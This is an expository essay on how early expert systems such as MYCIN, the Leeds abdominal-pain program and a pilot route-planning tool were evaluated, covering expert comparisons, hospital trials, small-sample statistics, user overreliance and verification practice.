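Other researchers took up both ideas. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a later project to combine the domino model with Hammond's rules in a new system for managing cancer treatment. Its summary describes the rules as a technique for dealing with unforeseeable hazards, which overstates what they can do unless "unforeseeable hazards" means unforeseen combinations of known effects. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) was a direct response to Weld and Etzioni's paper, published seven years earlier.

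The domino model stayed in practical use the longest. Fox and colleagues, who developed it, reported in 2013 that it had been successful in many clinical applications. Their judgement concerns the whole method, so it cannot show how much the safety rules contributed. A direct test would run the same cases with and without the hazard rules, and count both the dangerous treatments the rules stopped and the useful ones they blocked. Fox and Thomson acknowledged in 2003 that developers of clinical systems had so far paid more attention to whether their systems worked well than to whether they were safe.

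## Comparisons with human experts and trials in hospitals

MYCIN's builders wanted a formal test of its advice as early as 1973, because they thought praise from colleagues was poor evidence. They eventually ran three tests. In the first, five infection specialists at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with blood infections. In the second, five specialists from Stanford and five from elsewhere did a similar review. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter from the project, reports approval of about 75 per cent both times. This disappointed the builders, who had wanted most specialists to approve of the advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before any clinic used the program.

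The figure was hard to interpret, though, because nobody knew how a human specialist would have scored on the same test. The reviewers also knew they were assessing a computer, and some may have held it to a stricter standard. One reviewer doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

### Ten patients with meningitis

The third test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), mixed MYCIN's prescriptions with people's to hide which were the program's. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical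 student, and they could take as long as they liked and consult any book. The treatment that the county hospital's physicians had given made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, acted as judges. They received the ten prescriptions for each patient in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one came from a computer. Each judge wrote down a treatment of their own, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With eight judges and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings:

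| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| County hospital | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
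| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, so the study does not show that it was better than a good specialist. The scores as a whole varied more than chance would explain, but they included a student's score of 30 per cent. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that MYCIN compared favourably with Stanford's specialists is fair. The result was also impressive, since three of the five faculty members were qualified to be judges themselves.

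The summaries made the task easier than a real consultation in one respect, because somebody had already examined the patient, noticed what mattered and written it down. A physician using MYCIN on a ward would have had to do this first, and the test did not measure how the program performed when the physician had done it badly.

### What counted as the right answer

The gold standard is the answer against which testers score a program. MYCIN's builders used the specialists' judgment, so they counted the program as correct if it agreed with the specialists, even if both were wrong. They decided against using the organism that the laboratory eventually found, because a program might sensibly treat the four most likely bacteria and the patient turn out to have a rare fifth that no specialist expected. They also decided against using the patient's recovery, because some patients die despite the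 best treatment and others recover despite the wrong one.

Using experts' opinions as the standard is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a program performs like an expert, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the experts share. The choice of standard also changes the ranking. Faculty 5 came next to last in the judges' opinion but never missed a treatable organism. The county hospital's physicians never missed one either, partly because they prescribed more drugs. They gave two or three in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs make a treatment less likely to miss the organism, but they can be toxic or lead to further infections.

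In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalysed the judges' 800 ratings and found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1 per cent of the time on average. The judges accepted 53.5 per cent of the prescriptions overall. If they had accepted that proportion at random, any two would still have agreed about half the time, so their agreement was only about nine percentage points better than chance. Letsinger checked whether a few unusual cases, differences in strictness or rival schools of thought explained the disagreement, but none accounted for much of it.

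Some of the ratings were also plainly inconsistent. In 15 instances a judge rejected a treatment identical to the one they had just recommended, and in 22 a judge rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. Some of these judges may have been reacting to the doses, which they were supposed to ignore.

Letsinger also scored the judges against one another where their own recommendations matched one of the ten prescriptions. The judges averaged about 70 per cent, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. The comparison somewhat favours the judges, because they could have looked at the prescriptions before writing their own. But it suggests that MYCIN ranked first partly because of which other prescribers it was compared with.

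The original target of 90 per cent was probably unrealistic, since no human prescriber came near it. Rushby concluded that developers should agree on the standard before building and set it with human performance in mind. This is sensible for a program that gives advice as good as a specialist's, but less helpful for deciding whether the advice is safe, because a recommendation can be dangerous even when disagreement among specialists makes the danger harder to recognise.

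Few expert systems received even this much testing. *The Problem of Evaluation* names only one other principal example, PROSPECTOR, which dealt with mineral deposits, and says that essentially nobody had formally assessed an expert system with its intended users. Yu and colleagues did not settle how MYCIN would affect patients. The most extensive evidence about effects on patients came from a different kind of program.

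### Abdominal pain in Leeds

F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Most patients with such pain have either appendicitis, which needs an operation, or pain that goes away without one. The program compared each new patient with records of earlier ones using Bayes's theorem rather than if-then rules. The theorem gives the probability of a disease from how common it is and how often it produces the observed findings.

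Suppose, for example, that the records contain 100 patients with appendicitis and 200 with pain that needed no surgery, and that 60 of the first group and 20 of the second had a certain sign. Of the 80 patients with the sign, 60 had appendicitis, so the probability that a new patient with the sign has appendicitis is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

Strictly speaking, this was not an expert system, because its knowledge came from counting patients and not from interviewing specialists. But the program could use either source. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) compared two versions of it on the same 472 patients. One took its probabilities from 600 earlier patients and the other from the estimates of six clinicians.

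De Dombal's team had carried out their first trial in 1971, with 304 patients admitted to a surgical unit in Leeds. They entered the findings of the registrar, a fairly senior trainee surgeon, into the program and kept its answer from the clinical team. The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8 per cent of cases, while the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent. The program correctly identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly indicated appendicitis in 6 patients whose pain had no surgical cause, while the clinicians wrongly suspected it in 27.

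The program was better than the surgeons on average, but its failures are more informative about safety. It could choose only among seven diagnoses, so it could not have named the right disease for eight patients who had some other condition that needed urgent surgery, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. These eight cases, nearly a third of its 25 failures, are examples of the brittleness that McCarthy described.

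Researchers also decided which patients to include. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, excluded 341 of 1,537 patients in Leeds because they had been in pain for more than a week, had pain that was incidental to some other condition, or were no longer in pain when they arrived. It makes sense to test a program on the problem it was built for, but a busy doctor might enter such a patient's details into the program anyway, and the trial's results would not apply to that patient.

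### Eight hospitals

The Leeds trial showed that the program was accurate, but not whether patients benefited, because the surgeons never saw its answers. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial that could test this, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres in England. The researchers recorded 4,075 cases before the system was introduced and 12,662 afterwards. Doctors filled in a standard form for each patient, and a small computer compared the findings with those of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries.

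| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated at surgery, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Bad management errors | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The first two rows cover accuracy and the others what happened to patients. A "bad management error" was a decision that delayed necessary surgery by 24 hours or otherwise put the patient's life at risk. Fewer such errors and fewer perforated appendixes are benefits to patients, and better evidence of safety than any score for diagnosis. Surgeons also did fewer unnecessary operations, so the lower perforation rate was not just a result of operating more readily. The fall in deaths might have been due to chance (p = 0.34), since few patients died in either period.

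The computer's share of the improvement is less clear. At four of the centres, Adams and colleagues gave groups of doctors different kinds of help. Accuracy was 45.7 per cent at the start, 56.7 per cent with paper forms alone and 64.8 per cent with forms and computers. More than half of the gain therefore came from the forms, which led junior doctors to ask the right questions. Doctors who also received feedback on their own performance averaged at least 68 per cent at every hospital.

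The trial's main before-and-after results also had no comparison group from the same period. The patients were similar in the two periods, but doctors may have taken more care because they knew their diagnoses were being checked. Adams and colleagues thought the whole package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to work properly, and they did not credit the computer with all of the improvement. This hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the package, but it considerably weakens the trial as evidence that computer advice is safe.

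The program's own first choice was right in 68.2 per cent of the cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, far below the 91.8 per cent in Leeds. Doctors had left out some cases because they thought the diagnosis was obvious, and adding those raised the figure to just over 70 per cent. Less experienced doctors were now examining the patients, and their findings may have been less reliable, but the patients and hospitals also differed. Although the Leeds result was not repeated in ordinary use, *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, a much later paper on the same problem, still cites 91.8 per cent as the best result with any diagnostic aid, against 40 to 73 per cent in earlier investigations of diagnosis.

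The program was therefore wrong about three times in ten, and its value depended on doctors noticing its mistakes. Adams and colleagues considered whether doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer, but thought this had not happened. The fall in serious errors gives their view some support. But their totals combine cases the program got right with cases it got wrong, so a large benefit in the first group could hide some harm in the second. Detecting such harm requires a study of how people respond to wrong advice.

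Other evaluations did not measure patient outcomes. In a 1994 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Berner and colleagues compared only the diagnoses made by four diagnostic programs.

### A cheaper competitor

A program that matches human experts may still not be worth its cost if a much simpler method does as well. Rushby pointed to linear models, which psychologists had used since the 1950s to study expert judgement. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To predict a student's university grades, for example, it might add the student's school marks and test scores after putting both on the same scale.

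The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reviewed studies of such models. Rushby quotes their results for predicting grades at the University of Oregon, where 1 would be perfect correlation with the actual grades and 0 would be none:

| Method of prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Expert judges | 0.37 |
| Linear models of the judges' own predictions | 0.43 |
| Linear models with random weights | 0.51 |
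| Linear model with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Best-fitting linear model | 0.69 |

A model of a judge can do better than the judge because it applies the same weights every time, while the judge's weights vary from student to student. Even random weights work fairly well if a higher value on each item predicts a better result regardless of the other items. Dawes and Corrigan also expected linear models to do best where both the information and the outcome are hard to measure exactly. The best-fitting model has an advantage in the table because its weights came from the actual grades, but the equal weights needed no fitting.

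Rushby therefore proposed that a linear model serve as a "floor" for an expert system that makes this kind of judgement. If the system cannot clearly beat the model, there is little reason to build it. The floor applies to a system's usual performance, so it does not replace a minimum competency requirement, which limits how badly the system may perform. Linear models do not recognise exceptional cases, and a program could easily beat one on average and still make a disastrous mistake.

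Rushby knew of only one direct comparison between linear models and an expert system. The task was to predict the severity of hailstorms from radar images. Researchers fitted a linear model to each of seven forecasters' predictions for 75 storms. On those storms, six of the seven models beat the expert system, and so did a linear model of the expert system itself. On a larger set of 453 cases, the expert system beat all the linear models, but its skill score was only 0.38 against 0.36 for the best of them, and it had cost far more to build. The linear models probably did better on the 75 storms because the researchers had fitted them to those same storms.

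He also suggested using linear models to save specialists' time. Testers could run thousands of cases through both programs, send those where the answers differed to a specialist, and check a sample of those where they agreed. This would find many ordinary errors. It would work less well for rare and dangerous cases if neither program had the relevant information, because both might then give the same wrong answer.

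### What ten cases can show

MYCIN never missed a treatable organism in its ten meningitis cases. How often might it have done so in other, similar cases? Suppose a program fails in a proportion p of cases, and that the test cases are a random sample. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and the limit is

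p ≈ 3/n.

For ten cases this gives 30 per cent, and the exact calculation gives 26 per cent. A program that fails one patient in four could therefore still get a perfect score on ten cases. Fifty cases without a failure would lower the limit to about 6 per cent, and 300 would lower it to 1 per cent. To show that a program fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

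Even this assumes that the test cases resemble those the program will meet in use. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose varied and difficult cases, because ten consecutive patients might have had much the same illness. This made the test more demanding, but the 26 per cent limit therefore applies to similarly difficult cases of meningitis and not to a hospital's usual patients. They added that MYCIN had also gone through several hundred other cases, which "confirmed its competence". They gave no count of failures for these, and a case that leads builders to correct a rule is no longer an independent test of the corrected program.

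The number of cases was small because each judge had to study ten complicated patients and rate 100 prescriptions. Some judges in the previous study had taken more than a year to return their forms, so three thousand cases would not have been feasible. Engineers testing a program that diagnoses machines can sometimes avoid this problem by putting faults into a simulated circuit, giving the program the symptoms and checking its answers automatically, but nobody had a comparable simulation of a patient with meningitis.

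Rushby suspected that the cost of human judges also explained why other formal tests of AI software were small, such as the fifty-case test of R1, a program for configuring computers. He thought such tests therefore seemed intended to show that a system could work well, not to find out how often it worked badly. He suggested that testers look for bad behaviour directly. Reviewers can spot an absurd recommendation much faster than they can grade a good one, so they could check many more cases. This would not give a failure rate, because the testers would be choosing cases likely to cause trouble, but it might find the most important failures.

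Statistical comparisons with experts can also hide these failures. Rushby describes a method from Robert O'Keefe in which testers take the difference between the program's answer and the expert's in each case, then calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. If the interval contains zero, they may consider the program acceptable. Suppose a program gives the same dose as the expert to eight patients, a dose 100 mg too high to the ninth and a dose 100 mg too low to the tenth. The average difference is zero, so the program passes, although two patients may be in danger. Testing fewer cases also widens the interval, which makes it easier for a poor program to pass.

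The MYCIN ratings had a similar limitation, because "not acceptable" covered everything from a second-best drug to a fatal one. In the three cases where most judges did not accept MYCIN's advice, the program had prescribed penicillin alone, while many of the judges preferred a combination of drugs or, in one case, a different combination without penicillin. None of the three treatments missed the organism. A program that gave excellent advice most of the time and lethal advice the rest could also have scored 65 per cent.

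## Experiments on people using an expert system's advice

Defenders of expert systems often relied on having a person read the advice and then decide. McCarthy expected physicians to supply the common sense that MYCIN lacked, the Boden working party was most comfortable with systems that assisted somebody who knew the field, and supervision by a competent person became a ground for exempting some systems from regulation. If people either rely on a decision aid completely or ignore it, as in Rushby's folklore, this safeguard does little good, because users will either miss the system's mistakes or get no benefit from its good advice.

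Rushby made the remark in a footnote and gave no evidence for it. The medical trials could not test it, because none measured how people responded to wrong advice. To test the safeguard, experimenters have to give people some advice known to be poor, make sure the evidence against it is available to them, and compare their decisions with those of similar people who did not receive the advice.

Builders usually tested an expert system's competence before trying it on users. Rushby repeats a recommendation from Gaschnig and colleagues to test in this order. If users then reject the program, the builders know that bad advice is not the reason. But testers who wait until the advice is good will seldom see how people handle bad advice.

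### Thirty pilots

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran an experiment that met most of these conditions. Their subjects were 30 airline pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot spent about three hours, half of it in training, with a computer tool for changing an aircraft's route in flight. The tool showed a map with the current weather and the forecast for an hour later, and calculated the fuel and time any route would need.

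The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in details such as altitude and fuel.
- In the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these functions, and it also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

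The tool calculated routes instead of applying a specialist's rules, so it was not quite an expert system in the usual sense. But it had the weakness McCarthy complained of. It treated the weather forecast as certain, and its suggestions did not warn the pilot when this mattered.

All the pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud as they did so. The instructions for the automatic version said that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or develop their own. The main differences were these:

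| Number of pilots (of 10) | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 1: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Flight 3: worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Flight 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flight 4: chose a northern route like the computer's | 5 | 5 | 7 |

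On the first flight, from Portland towards Chicago, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way. All 30 pilots went north of it. Most of those who could get a route from the computer accepted one that passed close to the storm, while six of the ten who sketched their own stayed further away. Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable, so taking the computer's advice was not a mistake. But the pilots who took it had thought less about the chance that the forecast was wrong, and this mattered much more on the third flight.

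### The route between two storms

The third flight went from Cheyenne to San Antonio through thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. Under its strictest limits, which allowed no turbulence or rain, the computer suggested a route to the east that passed between two severe storms that might grow and merge, and very close to where another intense storm was forecast. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, so an airline pilot had good reason to distrust this route. A route to the west was better, although part of it was turbulent. The experimenters chose this flight because they knew the computer's suggestion would be poor.

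Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted the eastern route, as did three with the request version and one of the ten with the sketching version, who had drawn it himself. Layton and colleagues stressed that a design could lead 40 per cent of pilots to choose a poor plan. That figure is better compared with the 10 per cent who chose the same plan unaided, and with groups this small the difference is weak evidence that the automatic version was less safe. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time. The evidence for a difference on the first flight is much stronger. Layton and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance at less than 0.4 per cent.

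Rushby's folklore does not describe these pilots well, because they neither ignored the computer nor simply obeyed it. Six of the ten with the automatic version rejected the poor suggestion, and nine worked out more than one kind of route before deciding, more than in either of the other groups. However, some pilots considered a better route and still chose the worse one.

The order of the flights may have influenced the result. The computer had given acceptable suggestions on the first two flights, so the pilots had some reason to trust it on the third. In ordinary use, people would build up far more trust in a good tool before its first serious mistake. But nobody's life depended on the choice, and a pilot responsible for real passengers might have examined the eastern route more carefully, or had less time to do so.

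### How good pilots came to accept it

Overreliance means accepting a system's advice when the evidence at hand should have led the user to reject it. Four pilots with the automatic version did this on the third flight. But Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation, because it names the outcome without identifying which part of the design produced it. They used the pilots' spoken thoughts to look for a more specific explanation.

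On the first flight, the pilots' choices apparently depended on what they had to look at. Pilots who sketched a route had to build it one leg at a time. At one navigation point, they had to choose between staying north of the storm and turning towards their destination, and to do this they looked at a close view of the map, which showed the storm next to the shorter leg. Several then asked themselves what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the pilots who received a complete route from the computer looked at it on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. All three versions of the system gave access to the same weather information, but only sketching made the pilots look at the relevant part of it when they had to choose.

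Early advice also narrowed the search on this flight. Four of the ten sketching pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the 20 others did. A narrower search cannot fully explain the results of the third flight, where the pilots with automatic suggestions searched more widely than the rest. Several of them made a mistake when they compared the routes. They noted the computer's eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected the western one only because it had moderate turbulence in its last third. They had no other plausible candidate, so they chose the eastern route. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

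Starting with the computer's suggestion thus gave it an unfair advantage. The pilots examined the western route for turbulence, but they did not examine the eastern route in the same way for the danger that the storms would merge. The turbulence was also easy to see because the tool displayed it beside each part of the route, but the tool gave no figure for how wrong the forecast might be.

People can make this kind of mistake without any advice. The pilot who sketched an eastern route chose each leg by picking whichever of the next few points was furthest from the nearest storm. This took him east, and he never compared the whole route with one to the west. Sketching one leg at a time had encouraged caution on the first flight, but on the third it helped lead this pilot into danger. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple rule that designers should keep people involved by avoiding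 automation.

The designers had predicted that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not expected this to affect the first flight. Like the pilots, on that flight they had not properly considered that the storm might move. The experiment exposed this oversight, which is a good reason to test a system on its intended users even when its designers think they know how people will behave.

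### The user as a source of data

The pilots could look at any part of the weather map. Many expert systems gave the user less freedom, because the program chose the questions and the user supplied the answers. One concern is that this reduces the user to collecting data. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) examined how technicians interact with such a program when they use it to help repair equipment.

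An invented example shows how this could defeat the safeguard. An expert system for pumps prompts a technician for the bearing temperature, the pressure and the motor speed, then advises a new bearing. The technician has noticed oil on the floor, which points to a failed seal, but no question mentions oil, so the program never receives this information. The oil would have been an important clue to a technician looking for the cause, but one who is only fetching readings has formed no theory of the fault to compare with the program's answer.

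The program can give bad advice even when its rules are sound and every answer it receives is accurate, because its questions may not cover the decisive fact. Only the technician can notice the omission. The technician's alertness therefore matters most in the cases where the program's way of working has left the technician with the least to do.

One remedy is to design the person's part of the job along with the program's. Rushby mentions a proposal to treat the two as a single system and design the machine accordingly. He also argues that a decision aid should be judged by whether it helps the user do the job, for example by making it easier to weigh several courses of action, and not as if it made the decisions itself. On this view, the program's accuracy is one of the things to measure and may not be the most important.

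### Explanations that leave things out

The usual explanation listed the rules a program had applied. Rushby reports Bell's objection that users may also need to know what information the system did not use. Suppose a program recommends an action and reports that it used facts A and B but not C. A user who thinks C is important has reason to be suspicious, because the program may have no rule for it. The user also has reason to be suspicious if the program did use C but it made no difference to the answer.

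Explanation facilities of the 1980s did not provide this. Rushby thought they served more to justify the program's decision than to alert the user to weaknesses in how the program had reached it. His complaint is more specific than Nicholls's claim that a display of reasoning only makes people trust a system more. If Bell was right, explanations that included the omissions could make people more suspicious in the right cases.

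Layton and colleagues did not set out to test explanations, but their experiment with pilots contains an example of the problem. The automatic version's instructions explained that the suggested route avoided all turbulence and rain, which was true of the forecast weather. A note in Bell's style would have added that the computer had not accounted for possible errors in the forecast, which was what the pilot most needed to know on the third flight.

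A complete list of what a program leaves out would be useless because it would include almost everything. Somebody has to choose the few omissions that matter, but a builder who knew that a fact was important would often have written a rule for it. Bell's idea is therefore most useful for limits that builders know about but have not been able to remove, such as the tool's treatment of forecasts. It would not have helped with the oil on the floor if nobody had thought of it.

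### What the advice was worth

Without the computer's suggestions, some pilots chose worse routes. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could go north or south of a storm. The storm looked smaller to the south, but there were headwinds on that side and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, and three pilots in this group had never opened the wind map. The southern routes used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north. On the third flight, one sketching pilot went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the better western route.

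Whether the suggestions do more good than harm overall depends on how often they are poor and how bad the consequences are. Let b be the proportion of flights on which the suggestion is poor, h the harm of an inefficient route and H the harm of a dangerous one. On flights like the second, automatic suggestions reduced the proportion of inefficient choices from 0.4 to 0. On flights like the third, they raised the proportion of dangerous choices from 0.1 to 0.4. If every flight resembled one or the other, the suggestions would be worth having when

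0.4 × (1 − b) × h > 0.3 × b × H.

If one suggestion in a hundred is poor, the computer does more good than harm as long as a dangerous choice is less than 132 times as bad as an inefficient one. If one in ten is poor, the limit falls to 12. These figures come from ten pilots per version and one flight of each kind, so they only illustrate the trade-off. They also somewhat favor the computer, because its help was most useful on the second flight. Losing eight minutes is minor, and flying into a severe thunderstorm could easily be more than 132 times as bad. A tool can therefore save time on nearly every flight and still do more harm than good because of its few mistakes.

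The pilots were enthusiastic about the tool, and one said in praise that using it was "like delegating responsibility". Layton and colleagues took the pilots' comments as support for the overall design, and the tool did help with most flights. But a pilot who feels he has delegated responsibility may also feel less need to check the route, so praise from users is poor evidence that they are supervising a system well.

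### Criticism instead of an answer

*Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes programs that wait for the user to propose a decision instead of proposing one first. The program then checks the proposal against the information it has about the situation, points out possible risks, and suggests improvements or alternatives. Hammond's OaSiS combined the two approaches by suggesting a cancer treatment first and then criticising any change the physician made to it.

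Researchers at Ohio State University tried criticism on a task in blood laboratories. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to find out which antibodies are in a patient's blood, because some would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes samples of the patient's blood with red cells of known types and sees which ones react. If only cells that carry a substance called K react, an antibody to K would explain all the reactions. But if every test cell that carries another substance, E, also carries K, the patient could also have an antibody to E, hidden by the antibody to K. Smith, Heinz Obradovich and colleagues, in *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system*, call this masking and list it with unreliable test results among the reasons the task is hard.

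A program that gives answers would name the antibodies. A critiquing program would let the technologist write down "K" and then point out that E had not been ruled out and that the technologist should test a cell that carries E without K. The technologist has to form a theory before the program comments, which avoids the passivity of a user who only collects data. The program also cannot bias the technologist by showing its own answer first, as the flight tool did.

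In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared two groups of medical technologists on four cases. One group used a critiquing expert system and the other had no decision support. The group with the critic misidentified antibodies less often, and a difference of that size would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million. This is much stronger evidence that a decision aid made a difference than anything from the pilots' third flight.

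Neither group received answers, so this result is not evidence that criticism works better than answers. A conventional expert system might have reduced the errors just as much on cases its knowledge covered. The argument for criticism concerns the cases a program's knowledge does not cover. To settle it, experimenters would have to give a program that criticizes and a program that gives answers the same gap in their knowledge, then compare the users' mistakes. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* examined this design question for the same laboratory task, exploring alternative kinds of expert system and their effects on the user.

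The pilots' third flight suggests that a critic would not always be safer. If the flight tool had criticised routes but still treated the forecast as certain, it would have warned a pilot who sketched the better western route about turbulence. It would not have warned a pilot who sketched the eastern route, and that pilot might have taken the silence for approval. A critic protects users from the mistakes its builders foresaw, and users who form an answer beforehand have only a somewhat better chance of noticing the rest.

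Criticism also requires a user who can produce a reasonable first answer, as a trained technologist can. A novice or someone with very little time may not be able to. On the second flight, the pilots needed help mainly because there were so many possible routes, and a computer that searched them all was useful from the start. With a program that only criticized their routes, they could have learned about the headwinds only after spending time drawing the wrong one. Giving an answer is therefore more helpful when there are many possibilities to search and the program's knowledge covers what matters. The case for criticism is stronger when a competent user makes predictable mistakes.

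Layton and colleagues suggested some intermediate designs for later work, which their experiment did not test. The computer could show the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them, or it could withhold any route that came too close to a developing storm. An airline could also have flight crews and dispatchers, who help to plan flights from the ground, check each other's proposed routes. They warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one that the computer had not found.

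### From pilots to language models

All of these users were specialists doing a job they knew. The pilots had far more experience than most people who take advice from a computer, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's experience and performance. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how they later gave the identical experiment to 27 airline dispatchers, who were also specialists. Someone without specialist knowledge, such as a benefits claimant, might accept poor advice more often or distrust the computer more, and we cannot tell which from an experiment with pilots.

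Professionals now also take advice from large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions on almost any subject. *Criticality* (2026) includes a preliminary study of five professional decision-makers who used such models in their work. They complained that answers were far too long and made claims without evidence. They also complained of unstated assumptions, which reduced their trust in the models. Bell had wanted explanations to reveal similar gaps. The study did not give participants poor advice and count how often they followed it, so it cannot show whether the pilots' mistakes would be more or less common with a language model.

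## Surveys of builders and reports from systems in use

Experiments like the one with the airline pilots can show why people accept bad advice, but not how builders normally tested their programs or how the programs performed after release. Evidence on those questions comes from surveys, engineers who joined working projects, and people who went back to a program after it had been in use for a while.

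### The vicious circle

Green and Keyes wrote in 1987 that customers did not require verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it. Nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and builders did not do it because no customer required it. Rushby called this a vicious circle. He thought expert systems needed such checks more than conventional programs did, since the usual way of building them made them unreliable.

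Someone could break the circle by teaching builders to verify and validate expert systems, or customers could begin to insist on it. Engineers from IBM and NASA's Johnson Space Center tried teaching, but first they wanted to know whether there was a problem. French, Culbert and Hamilton recall in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation* that the complaints rested on theory and limited personal experience, while many expert systems seemed successful.

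Hamilton, Kelley and Culbert surveyed expert system projects at NASA, other government agencies and private companies, and reported the results in 1991. Fewer than half of the projects had written requirements of any kind. Over 60 per cent had particular difficulty with test coverage, the proportion of a program that its tests exercise. Follow-up interviews showed that many developers did not know the existing techniques for measuring it, perhaps because many were specialists in the system's subject with little programming experience.

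Some techniques were simple. Rushby had suggested in 1988 that tests should make every rule apply at least once and, as a stricter standard, also make every rule fail to apply at least once. A developer can check this with a tally. Rushby had no comparable method for combinations of rules, which he left to research. Green and Keyes were therefore partly right that nobody knew how to test expert systems, but some builders hadn't heard of methods that already existed.

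The survey also found that expert systems in use were generally less accurate or reliable than their users and developers had expected. The surveyors could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high, and without written requirements they had little to judge either against. French and colleagues, who summarise the survey, do not give the number of projects or explain how the surveyors chose them, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

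*Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, cites this survey and a 1991 survey by O'Leary as evidence that by then developers were validating their expert systems and sometimes overspent their budgets to do it. The developers found the work slow and difficult, especially checking that the knowledge was complete and correct.

### Teaching the methods

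The IBM and NASA group developed a four-day workshop covering more than fifty techniques and taught it several times to NASA's developers, who responded very favourably. But when the teachers contacted a few students several weeks after each course, by far the most common answer was that they had not yet had a chance to use what they had learned. French and colleagues suspected that the people who had time to attend were between projects.

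The researchers then worked directly with two NASA projects, including the Bus Loss Smart System (BLSS), which helped flight controllers on the ground diagnose faults in the space shuttle's electrical supply. In most projects of this kind, one flight controller was the expert, the developer and the user. This avoids misunderstandings between a specialist and an engineer, but it also means nobody else has to understand the program or ask why it works as it does. The controllers thought inspections cost too much, and they regarded requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". They treated their programs as prototypes, few of which had been certified as official mission control software.

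To test BLSS, a flight controller wrote a script of events, and the programmer ran it with real telemetry to check the program's output. The team also added special rules that made certain events happen at set times. There were about ten of these cases, and the team considered testing finished once BLSS passed them all. Like MYCIN's ten meningitis cases, these were too few to rule out a high failure rate, and they were not a random sample.

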